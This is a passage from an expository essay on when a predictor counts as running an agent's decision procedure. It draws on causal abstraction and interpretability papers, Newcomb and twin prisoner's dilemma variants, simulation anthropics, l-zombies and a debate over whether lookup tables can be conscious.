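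Counting states does not help with neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units whose activations can be any number. Information in a network is often spread over many units, so researchers look for a reversible mapping that re-encodes each layer. They make the replacement in the new encoding and translate back. They usually find the mapping by training it until the results agree with the proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The main further assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that some state of each layer can produce any given output.

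The result holds because, if every layer still identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would do. If every output is also reachable from every layer, the mapping can then select a state that produces the right output.

Unlike Putnam's argument about the rock, this theorem applies only to a network that already gives the right outputs. For such networks, a structure criterion that puts no limits on the mapping is equivalent to the function criterion.

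The experiments are more troubling, because they include networks that cannot perform the task. In one, small networks received four lists of numbers and had to distinguish cases where both the first two and the last two matched, or neither pair did, from cases where only one pair matched. Trained networks were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers proposed an algorithm that makes the two comparisons separately and then combines them. Linear mappings, which only rotate or reflect the space of activations, fitted the algorithm to the third layer much less well than to the earlier ones, while flexible non-linear mappings fitted it to every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible mappings also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which cannot perform the task.

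Sutter and colleagues found the same with language models. The models had to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other by naming the recipient. The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the two names appear. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping fitted it almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own.

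An untrained model that cannot name the recipient is not running an algorithm for doing so. The mapping must therefore be producing the match, and a perfect score shows only that the network and the mapping together behave like the algorithm. An agent that used such a score to decide whether a predictor runs its decision procedure could wrongly attribute that procedure to a predictor that has no information about it.

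One reply is to test the mapping on cases unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a different set for testing, the mapping failed. They say their theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting, or fitting the particular cases while missing the general pattern. But their learned mappings worked on new examples of the kind they had been trained on, so this test rules out some false matches and may miss others.

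Another reply is to allow only linear mappings. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The same paper links the issue to the question of which operations on a low-level system can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues are somewhat inclined to favour linear mappings, because the scores of these mappings tracked the models' real abilities, but they say they cannot give an argument for this intuition. They recommend deciding case by case.

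Limiting the mapping's length would also help, since a mapping that contains the whole algorithm can make almost anything fit. This is the same remedy as for rocks and economies, and it has the same weakness with an agent as small as A, because the mapping that reveals *U* and *V* in B takes two multiplications and a subtraction, and A's own calculation is hardly longer.

### Several algorithms in one network

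Restricting the mapping does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They looked for explanations in two ways.

In the first search, they removed units and connections to find every part of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85. They then listed the ways to read each part's units as logic gates, which averaged 535.8 per part and totalled 45,543. In the second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect results. They found 159 mappings, some for each algorithm.

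The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. In the second search, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that large language models might behave differently. But they also found 3,209 working parts in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so size alone does not seem to remove the problem.

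Many of these results don't undermine the structure criterion. An agent that wants to know whether a predictor runs its algorithm doesn't need to know where in the predictor the algorithm is, whether it occurs there twice, or which description of the predictor is the one true one. If the agent can write down its own algorithm, as A can, it only has to check whether that algorithm is among those that fit. The check can also give a negative result. In one network that Méloux and colleagues searched completely, only 4 of the 56 logical formulas they tried for "exclusive or" had a valid mapping, so interchange interventions ruled out the other 52 (our arithmetic).

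The results are a bigger problem for an agent that is itself a trained network and has no short source code to consult. If several algorithms fit the network equally well, the agent has several candidates for its own decision procedure, and a predictor may share only one of them. Choosing the simplest candidate may not help, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also consider a looser standard, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That would be enough for an agent that only wants to forecast the predictor's output, but not for one that wants to know whether it could be the program inside the predictor, because explanations that give the same outputs can describe different steps in between.

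*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is, and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models. This is closer to what the structure criterion requires. The algorithm still needs a standard for what counts as the same interpretation, and Blass and colleagues found no agreement on such a standard.

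### Treating the policy as a variable

Interchange interventions change one value during one run of a program. One can also ask what would change if the program had a different policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) addresses this question using graphs with two nodes for each variable, one for its value and one for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind a choice is the agent's decision rule, or policy.

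In a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow leads from the decision rule to the choice, and another leads from the decision rule to the mechanism that produces the forecast. A causal agent sets only the choice, but MacDermott and colleagues describe an agent using functional decision theory as setting the decision rule, which changes both the choice and the forecast.

Their graphs also show why an accurate predictor must respond to the agent's rule rather than its choice. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the agent takes one box if it sees that the million is missing and both if it sees the million. If the predictor tries to forecast the choice, and puts the million in only when it expects the agent to take one box, it is wrong every time. It can be right if it forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because that is a fact about the agent's rule.

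The twin prisoner's dilemma shows that "changing the rule" can mean two things. Each twin runs a rule compiled from the same source code. A physical change alters the compiled rule on one machine, so the other twin behaves as before. A logical change alters what the source code compiles to everywhere, so both twins change. An agent that chooses its rule by considering only physical effects takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast physically depends on the rule, but defects against its twin.

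Somebody could carry out the physical version with the box programs. Replacing A before the compiler and the programmers start work would change B and C but not D, in line with the origin criterion. MacDermott and colleagues suggest learning about such effects by randomly assigning decision rules to similar agents and observing the results.

The logical version is harder to apply because B's code differs from A's, so someone has to decide whether to draw an arrow between their rules. MacDermott and colleagues, like Yudkowsky and Soares, know of no method for discovering such arrows. They suggest that an evidential agent that chooses a whole decision rule is probably an adequate substitute, since it only needs to know about correlations. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a clear test for a different kind of arrow, which runs from a mechanism to a decision rule. It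 draws this arrow exactly when the best rule for the agent to adopt depends on that mechanism.

### The fixed table and the process that wrote it

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of dependence to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left with the same probability, these figures swap (our arithmetic), and a mouse that has had time to learn will choose left.

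To find out what the mouse cares about, the experimenters can cut some of the links. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such tests identify the right agents and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that only decisions adapt in this way.

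Suppose the prize in the opaque box falls to $400,000. Table C still gives the same 16 outputs, so the table alone is not an agent. A is not an agent as it stands either, because it stores the prize as 1,000,000 and neither of its two inputs reflects the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about a thermostat, which would operate as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, and about most trained policies that no longer learn.

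The verdict on the table changes if one includes the process that created it. A programmer who hears about the smaller prize can correct the figure in A, rerun A on the 16 inputs and update C, so the table and the programmer together are an agent. If she only copies what A returns and nobody corrects A, the table stays out of date. A table filled by coin tosses is not an agent even with its history included, because the coins would have landed the same way whatever the prize was. Kenton and colleagues compare systems of this kind to a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

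This test separates the copied table from the accidental one, as the origin criterion does, but it treats D differently. D's designer would also have written a different program for a smaller prize, so D and its designer together pass the test, although neither is connected to A. The test identifies systems that make decisions, but an agent needs another test to tell whether a system makes the agent's own decisions.

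The number of agents can also depend on how finely one describes a system. In a common machine learning design, a "critic" estimates how good each action would be and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals in a detailed graph of this design, but only one in a coarser graph that leaves out the critic's estimates. They regard both graphs as accurate, so their causal test does not pick out one correct level of description for the structure criterion.

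*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead counts a machine as an agent if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a POMDP and its behaviour as a solution to it. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state of its surroundings. This definition ignores how the machine was created, so if two lookup tables are physically identical, either both count as agents or neither does, even if a programmer filled in one and coin tosses determined the other.

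## What the agent believes about where it is, and what it then chooses

None of these tests gives a definite answer for every device a predictor might use, but an agent facing the boxes still has to choose. How much the lack of an answer matters depends on the stakes and on whether the agent thinks it might itself be running inside the predictor.

### Six predictors under three criteria

Suppose the clear box holds $1,000 and the accuracy is 0.99. As before, a careless assistant causes the errors after the device has answered, and the agent knows what kind of device the predictor uses but not what it answered. Five devices match the agent on all 16 inputs: an exact copy of A, the compiled program B, the independently designed program D, a table copied from A's outputs, and a table filled by coin tosses that happens to match. The sixth predictor uses only the agent's country of origin and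 forecasts whatever most agents from that country do.

The table shows what an agent that follows functional decision theory does under each criterion for deciding whether the prediction varies with its choice.

| Predictor's device | Function criterion | Structure criterion | Origin criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of A | varies, one box | varies, one box | varies, one box |
| Program B | varies, one box | fixed, both (or varies, one box, if redescription is allowed) | varies, one box |
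| Program D | varies, one box | fixed, both | fixed, both |
| Table copied from A | varies, one box | fixed, both | varies, one box |
| Table that matches by accident | varies, one box | fixed, both | fixed, both |
| Nationality | fixed, both | fixed, both | fixed, both |

An agent makes the same choice under any criterion when the predictor is an exact copy of it or a nationality statistic. An agent with a strict structure criterion chooses as a causal agent does, except against an exact copy. An evidential agent takes one box against each of the five matching devices, but takes both against the nationality predictor if it knows its own nationality.

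The accidental table is the clearest reason to doubt the function criterion. Suppose coin flips fill a new table for every game. The opaque box is full half the time whatever the agent does, so taking one box averages $500,000 and taking both averages $501,000. In the games where the relevant entry happens to match the agent's choice, taking one box averages $990,000 and taking both averages $11,000 (our arithmetic). This second pair of averages favours one box only because it leaves out the games where the agent took one box and found nothing, or took both and found a million.

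D is a harder case. If a fault made A take both boxes, D would still answer "one box", and the faulty A would average $991,000. But a good reason for A to take both boxes would probably have persuaded D's designer as well. So the verdict on D depends on how the agent imagines choosing differently. D's answer stays the same if the agent imagines a quirk of its own, but changes, along with any other competent solver's, if the agent imagines that the problem has a different right answer.

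The function criterion can also lead to circular reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay from 2026, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player has been psychologically identical to you until now, and defects. If the right response is to defect, you are both running the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. But if you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, which is a reason to defect. This circularity arises when the agent knows only that the two players were alike up to the moment of choice. It does not arise for two copies of a deterministic program with the same input, because if one copy defects, the other does too.

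### How sure the agent has to be

An agent that can't settle on a criterion can still work out how sure it needs to be. Let *q* be its credence that the device counts, *a* the sum in the clear box and *p* the accuracy. If the device counts, A's two averages apply, and one box gains (2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 − *a*. If the device doesn't count, one box simply loses *a*. Weighting the two results by *q* and 1 − *q* shows that one box is better when

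*q* × (2*p* − 1) × 1,000,000 > *a*.

With $1,000 and an accuracy of 0.99, this gives the same threshold of 1/980 as before. The table lists the threshold we calculated for every input. "Never" means that the agent takes both boxes even if it is certain that the device counts.

| Sum in the clear box | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
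| $200,000 | never | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| $500,000 | never | never | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| $900,000 | never | never | never | 0.92 |

In the standard problem, the choice of criterion hardly matters. An agent that gives the function criterion a 1% chance of being right should take one box against D, and even against the accidental table. With larger sums in the clear box, doubt about the criterion can change the choice. Suppose an agent gives 40% to the function criterion, 30% to a strict structure criterion and 30% to the origin criterion. Its credence that the device counts is then 70% for B and the copied table, and 40% for D and the accidental table. With $200,000 in the clear box and an accuracy of 90%, it takes one box against all four. With $500,000, it takes one box against B and the copied table and both boxes against the others. With $900,000 and an accuracy of 99%, it takes one box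 only against an exact copy (our arithmetic).

This method assumes that some fact settles which criterion is right, so the agent can be uncertain about it as it can about the weather. Oesterheld suspects that no fact settles whether a process implements an algorithm. If the same is true of which criterion is right, the 40% cannot be a probability of being correct. It could still express how much weight the agent gives to a way of reasoning, but then no set of weights would be better than another.

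Prisoner's dilemmas with ordinary payoffs leave less room for vagueness. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If the opponent counts, cooperating brings 3 and defecting brings 1. If it doesn't count, let *r* be the chance that it cooperates anyway. Cooperating is then worth 3*r*, and defecting is worth 5*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*r*, which is better by 1 + *r*. Cooperation therefore wins when 2*q* > (1 − *q*)(1 + *r*), or

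*q* > (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*).

The threshold is 1/3 against an opponent that otherwise always defects and 1/2 against one that otherwise always cooperates. It rises with *r* because defecting gains more against an opponent that cooperates. The agent with the 40–30–30 split cooperates with B and with the copied table whatever *r* is, but cooperates with D only if *r* is below 1/3 (our arithmetic).

Sometimes the agent can raise *q* by reasoning. In the earlier example, the twins' rooms had different door numbers, and it was unclear whether this difference in input mattered. One reply to the 2026 essay considers a similar case, with one twin in a red room and the other in a blue one. Suppose the program cooperates in the red room. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout its calculation gives another correct calculation, so the program also cooperates in the blue room. This proof works only if no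 step of the program treats the two colours differently, which a program can check about itself more easily than a person can.

### The chance of being the simulation

So far the causal agent has taken both boxes against every device. It may choose differently if it could be the program that the predictor is running. Suppose the predictor makes no errors and forecasts by running an exact copy of the agent, which sees the same boxes, and that both copies care about what the real agent wins. Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. By Neal's reasoning, taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not. One box is better when *s* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000, so *s* must exceed 1/1001. If the assistant makes errors 1% of the time, the simulation's choice of one box gains $980,000 on average, and the threshold becomes 1/981 (our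 arithmetic).

For other sums and accuracies, a causal agent that gives itself an even chance of being either takes one box when (2*p* − 1) × 1,000,000 exceeds *a*. This is program B's test rearranged, so the agent takes one box on the same ten inputs as A, although A uses the evidential calculation.

This reason for taking one box depends on there being another run that the agent might be in. A predictor that looks up its answer in a table creates no such run when it makes the forecast, because reading an entry involves no weighing of options. But the programmer may have filled in that entry earlier by giving A the same input and copying its answer. The agent might then be in that earlier run, in which case its choice would cause the entry. The agent could rule this out if it knew today's date, or anything else that was not available in the earlier run.

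Now suppose the programmer filled in the table without running A. She read A's code, simplified its inequality to B's threshold and worked out the 16 answers on paper. The table still meets the function criterion, and it meets the origin criterion because she derived it from A's program. An agent that uses either criterion treats the entry as varying with its choice and takes one box. A causal agent takes both, because no run of A produced the table and so it can't be uncertain about whether it is in that run. A causal agent can therefore choose differently when faced with two identical tables, depending on whether anybody ran A to make them.

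When the predictor reuses a table, an agent is less likely to be the run that filled the row, but the argument for taking one box still holds. If one run of A filled a row and the predictor has used it in 1,000 games, an agent that counts all the runs equally gives itself only a 1/1001 chance of being that run. But that run decided what went into 1,000 boxes, so an agent that cares about everybody's winnings expects to gain about $998,000 by taking one box. With a single simulation and a single game, it would expect to gain $499,500 (both figures are our arithmetic).

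### Beliefs about location that lead to the best policy

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, studied how far this idea extends. They looked for reasonable beliefs about location that would let a causal agent follow the ex ante optimal policy, the one it would have wanted to commit to before the problem began. They evaluated that commitment as an evidential agent would, by conditioning on the policy.

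Even with a simple predictor, the agent's choice can depend on how likely it thinks it is to be a simulation. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and follows its choice, which makes her 75% accurate. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, once in the simulation and once in reality. "Halfers" say that finding oneself in the problem is no evidence about the coin, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give each of the three possible positions equal probability, so the chance is 1/3. Both groups take only the opaque box when the clear box holds $1,000. If it holds $400,000, a thirder expects taking only the opaque box to gain 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,700, while a halfer expects it to lose $50,000. The thirder's choice agrees with the policy that is best ex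 ante, since taking only the opaque box averages $750,000 and taking both boxes averages $650,000 (our arithmetic).

Cooper and colleagues extend the thirders' rule to cases in which nobody simulates anyone. They call anything in the environment whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a "dependant", and describe the link by a dependence function. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice, with a drug that stops her forming memories in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability *x*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

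*F*(*x*) = 1/6 + 2*x*² − (4/3)*x*³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as though she were one of seven runs, six of them inside Theodora, and assign a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation.

A count of simulated choices can reproduce a dependence function only if it is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. (Dorothea's formula qualifies once one expands it in terms of *x* and 1 − *x*.) If the formula contains a square root, no fixed number of simulations will do. The general rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, avoids the problem by looking only at small changes. If the agent shifts its policy slightly towards some action, each dependant's policy also shifts towards some policy of its own.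 The weight *ρ* measures how fast it does so compared with the agent's. The agent's credence that it is at decision point *s* is

P(*s*) = *ρ*ₛ*N*ₛ / Σₜ *ρ*ₜ*N*ₜ,

where *ρ*ₛ is the weight of the dependant that acts at *s*, *N*ₛ is the expected number of times that *s* occurs, and the sum covers all decision points. The agent also assumes that if it is at *s*, its action becomes the policy towards which that dependant shifts.

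Their main theorem covers every differentiable dependence function, meaning one that has a slope everywhere. It states that a causal agent with these beliefs can stably follow a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the ex ante average payoff. "Stably" means that an agent that expects to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition, so the agent can always follow the best policy without giving up causal reasoning.

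The agent can also end up following a bad policy. Dorothea has three stable policies, which are to never cooperate, to cooperate about 36% of the time and to cooperate about 88% of the time. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best possible policy and averages about 2.19. Cooperating 36% of the time is the worst possible and averages about 1.68, while never cooperating averages 2.08 (our arithmetic). The theorem guarantees that the best policy is among the stable ones but gives Dorothea no way to choose it over the others.

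The result also depends on two assumptions. Dependants must randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that the result needs this condition. The dependence must also be at least continuous, which rules out a predictor who empties the box whenever the agent has any chance of taking both. They prove that in at least one problem with discontinuous dependence, no acceptable beliefs about location make the only optimal policy stable. Acceptable beliefs must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to being at a point that never occurs. They must also imply that taking an action as the copy makes that action more likely.

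The rule doesn't settle what an agent should literally believe about where it is. Many sets of weights satisfy it, and they recommend the same policies but give different credences. For example, one set gives an agent that expects to take one box against a 99% predictor a 1/2 chance of being the prediction. If it is the prediction, its choice changes the chance of a full box by 98 percentage points. Another set gives it a 2/3 chance of being the prediction, but its choice there changes the chance of a full box by 49 points (our arithmetic). Nothing in the problem shows which credence is right, as we would expect if credences are a way of tracking influence.

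Cooper and colleagues do offer a reason for taking such credences seriously. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, and so the agent should treat a perfect prediction as an exact copy of itself. On that view A might be the copied table, even if nobody ran A to make it. Block would presumably regard this as another reason to reject behaviourism. The rule also takes the dependence function as given. The agent must already have used some criterion to decide whether an accidental table changes with its policy, so it can't use the rule to choose between the criteria.

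The approach also differs from functional decision theory in what a choice affects. A causal agent that may be a simulation thinks it controls either the forecast or the real choice, but is unsure which. A functional agent supposes that its output changes both. This difference matters when the two copies want different things.

### Selfish simulations and known identities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects causal decision theory and denies that uncertainty about who you are can fix its problems. His main objection concerns selfish agents. Suppose each copy cares only about itself, and the predictor will switch off the simulation as soon as the simulation has chosen. The simulation gains nothing from a full box, so the agent's choice affects its own payoff only if it is the real agent. If the agent is 99% sure that both copies will take both boxes, its expected payoff is $5,000 for taking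 one box and $5,500 for taking both. If it cared about the real agent's winnings, taking one box would be better by $499,500.

One could answer that the simulation ought to care about the real agent. Carlsmith replies that this criticizes what the agent wants, which decision theorists usually take as given. He accepts that a causal agent may take one box if it is suitably altruistic, but he thinks selfish agents should take one box too.

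Carlsmith's strongest case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two deterministic copies of a program receive identical inputs. Uncertainty about which copy it is gives a selfish causal agent no reason to cooperate, because defecting earns either copy an extra $1,000. Carlsmith points out that whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the other's, so an agent that imagines cooperating while its twin defects is imagining something that can't happen.

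He then removes the uncertainty by giving one copy a blue hat and the other a red one, so that each knows which it is. He thinks they should still cooperate if their choices remain strongly correlated. Like MacAskill, he points out that a predictor may not need a simulation. These cases show that the simulation argument can't replace functional or evidential reasoning in general, but they don't show that it fails where its conditions hold.

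*Notes on can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith, challenges the question of which copy one is by comparing the copies to a person who has tossed a quantum coin and covered it with her hand. If both outcomes will occur, then before she looks there is no fact about whether she is the person who will see heads or the one who will see tails, because the two have not yet separated. If the same is true of an agent and its simulation, an agent that assigns a credence of one half to being the simulation is answering a question that has no answer until their observations differ. The comparison is imperfect because the person with the coin is a single physical system before she looks, whereas the agent and the simulation are two machines from the start. Someone who identifies with the program rather than with a machine will find this difference unimportant.

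### Agents that nobody runs

A predictor who works out an agent's answer on paper raises the possibility of an "l-zombie", a program that would carry out a person's thoughts if anybody ran it, but that nobody ever runs. If run, it would produce the words "I think, therefore I am". Benja Fallenstein explored this idea in two LessWrong posts, and Oesterheld later borrowed it. Fallenstein uses l-zombies to test how agents should reason and doesn't claim that they exist in our universe, which may be large enough to contain every possible person.

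In Fallenstein's test case, the predictor Omega has tossed a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It tells you that the coin landed heads, and lets you choose whether it creates a friendly AI or destroys humanity. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the AI if it predicted that you would choose destruction on heads, and destroyed humanity if it predicted that you would choose the AI. On average, a policy of choosing destruction saves humanity in 999 of 1,000 tosses and a policy of choosing the AI saves it in only one, even though the AI seems the easy choice to someone who has just heard "heads".

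Suppose that if the coin lands tails, humanity's fate means the version of you who hears "heads" never exists, and Omega predicts what that version would decide without simulating it. The predicted decision still affects what happens. That version can't reason "I exist, so the coin landed heads", because you use exactly the same reasoning and Omega's prediction depends on where it leads. Fallenstein concludes that people may use their own existence as evidence when forming beliefs, since everyone who actually has the thought is right, but should not rely on it when choosing a policy.

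The second post shows how an agent that updates on its own existence can choose badly. You wake in the year 2100 with a button that would have you tortured to death. Omega gives you the button only if either humanity flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or humanity died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. If the two fates were equally likely and Omega is right 99% of the time, an agent that conditions on having the button and on pressing it becomes 99% sure that humanity flourished (our arithmetic). It therefore presses, because pressing is evidence that humanity flourished. But pressing doesn't affect whether humanity survived, which was equally likely whatever Omega predicted. An agent that compares whole policies before taking the button into account recognises this and doesn't press.

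In the coin case, an agent that treats its existence as settled ignores something that depends on its policy. In the button case, an agent that conditions on its existence makes the opposite mistake and attributes to its policy something that doesn't depend on it. Even with an accurate belief about where it is, an agent therefore also needs a view about what varies with its choice.

Some readers doubted that anyone could predict an agent without running it. They argued that a person who works out a program's output line by line has run the program. Others replied that someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can predict, without following its steps, that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000. The programmer who reduced A to a single inequality falls between these two cases, because she followed a calculation, but a different one from A's.

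### Whether consciousness settles the matter

Some defenders of functional decision theory also say that an agent might be the simulation, including in reply to MacAskill's bomb case. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects this on two grounds. The first, which Neal's readers could already raise, is that a conscious person can't be an unconscious simulation. The second is Carlsmith's point about selfishness.

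Several readers replied that if consciousness makes a difference the person can notice, the simulation lacks something that influences her decision and so will not predict her well. That does not follow, because a simulation without experience could still produce the sentence "I know that I am conscious" and go on to make the same choice. This is of limited help to the objection, however. If the sentence leads the real person to take both boxes, it also leads the simulation to answer "both", and the opaque box is almost certainly empty.

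The objection therefore defeats a causal agent's reason for taking one box. If the person is right about her consciousness, her chance of being an unconscious simulation is zero, which is below the 1/1001 threshold. The objection doesn't affect the functional argument, which depends only on whether the forecast varies with her output and doesn't require her to think she might be inside the predictor.

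One reader replied on selfishness with a case in which somebody copies you and then asks one of the copies to choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two for the other. Before being copied, a selfish causal agent wants the chooser to give the other copy two scoops, because it then expects one scoop on average instead of half a scoop (our arithmetic). Once it has been copied and asked, it takes the one scoop for itself. The reader saw this as a fault in that kind of selfishness, although Carlsmith would say that people can want what they like.

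If the predictor uses a table, the objection also needs the premise that a table isn't conscious. Block assumed that a table isn't intelligent, and a recent dispute depends on the premise about consciousness. Erik Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) starts from how scientists could test a theory of consciousness. They compare the theory's prediction about a system with what they infer from the system's behaviour or reports. Suppose they replace the system with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The inference stays the same, but a prediction based on inner workings changes, so the two no longer match. If a theory's predictions are based only on outputs, it can never be wrong, because its prediction merely restates the inference.

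Hoel argues that this dilemma is especially damaging for large language models, because a language model is much closer than a brain is to a lookup table or other system that could replace it without changing its outputs. He concludes that no serious and testable theory can count large language models as conscious. He thinks theories of human consciousness can escape the dilemma if they are based on continual learning, since a brain changes with use, unlike a fixed table.

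*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* answers that nobody could build the table. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, can take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time from a vocabulary of 50,688. A complete table of its outputs would need about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. The essay argues that without a physical table there is no behaviour to observe, and so no inference that a theory's prediction could contradict. Hoel replied in the comments that limited resources don't protect a theory from refutation, since physicists would look for an alternative to general relativity even if the machine that would refute it were too large to build. He added that the table is the last in a chain of substitutes, and that his argument could use some of the others instead.

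Hoel's reply resembles that of Block, who needed his conversation machine only to be logically possible. It is a good reply if the question is what consciousness consists in. But an agent wondering where it is has a different question, because it can't be a table that doesn't exist. The size calculation shows that if an agent's inputs are long and varied, any device that can match the agent on all of them must do a good deal of processing. This makes it more likely that the predictor contains something the agent could be, but it doesn't prove that this thing is conscious or that it works the way the agent does.
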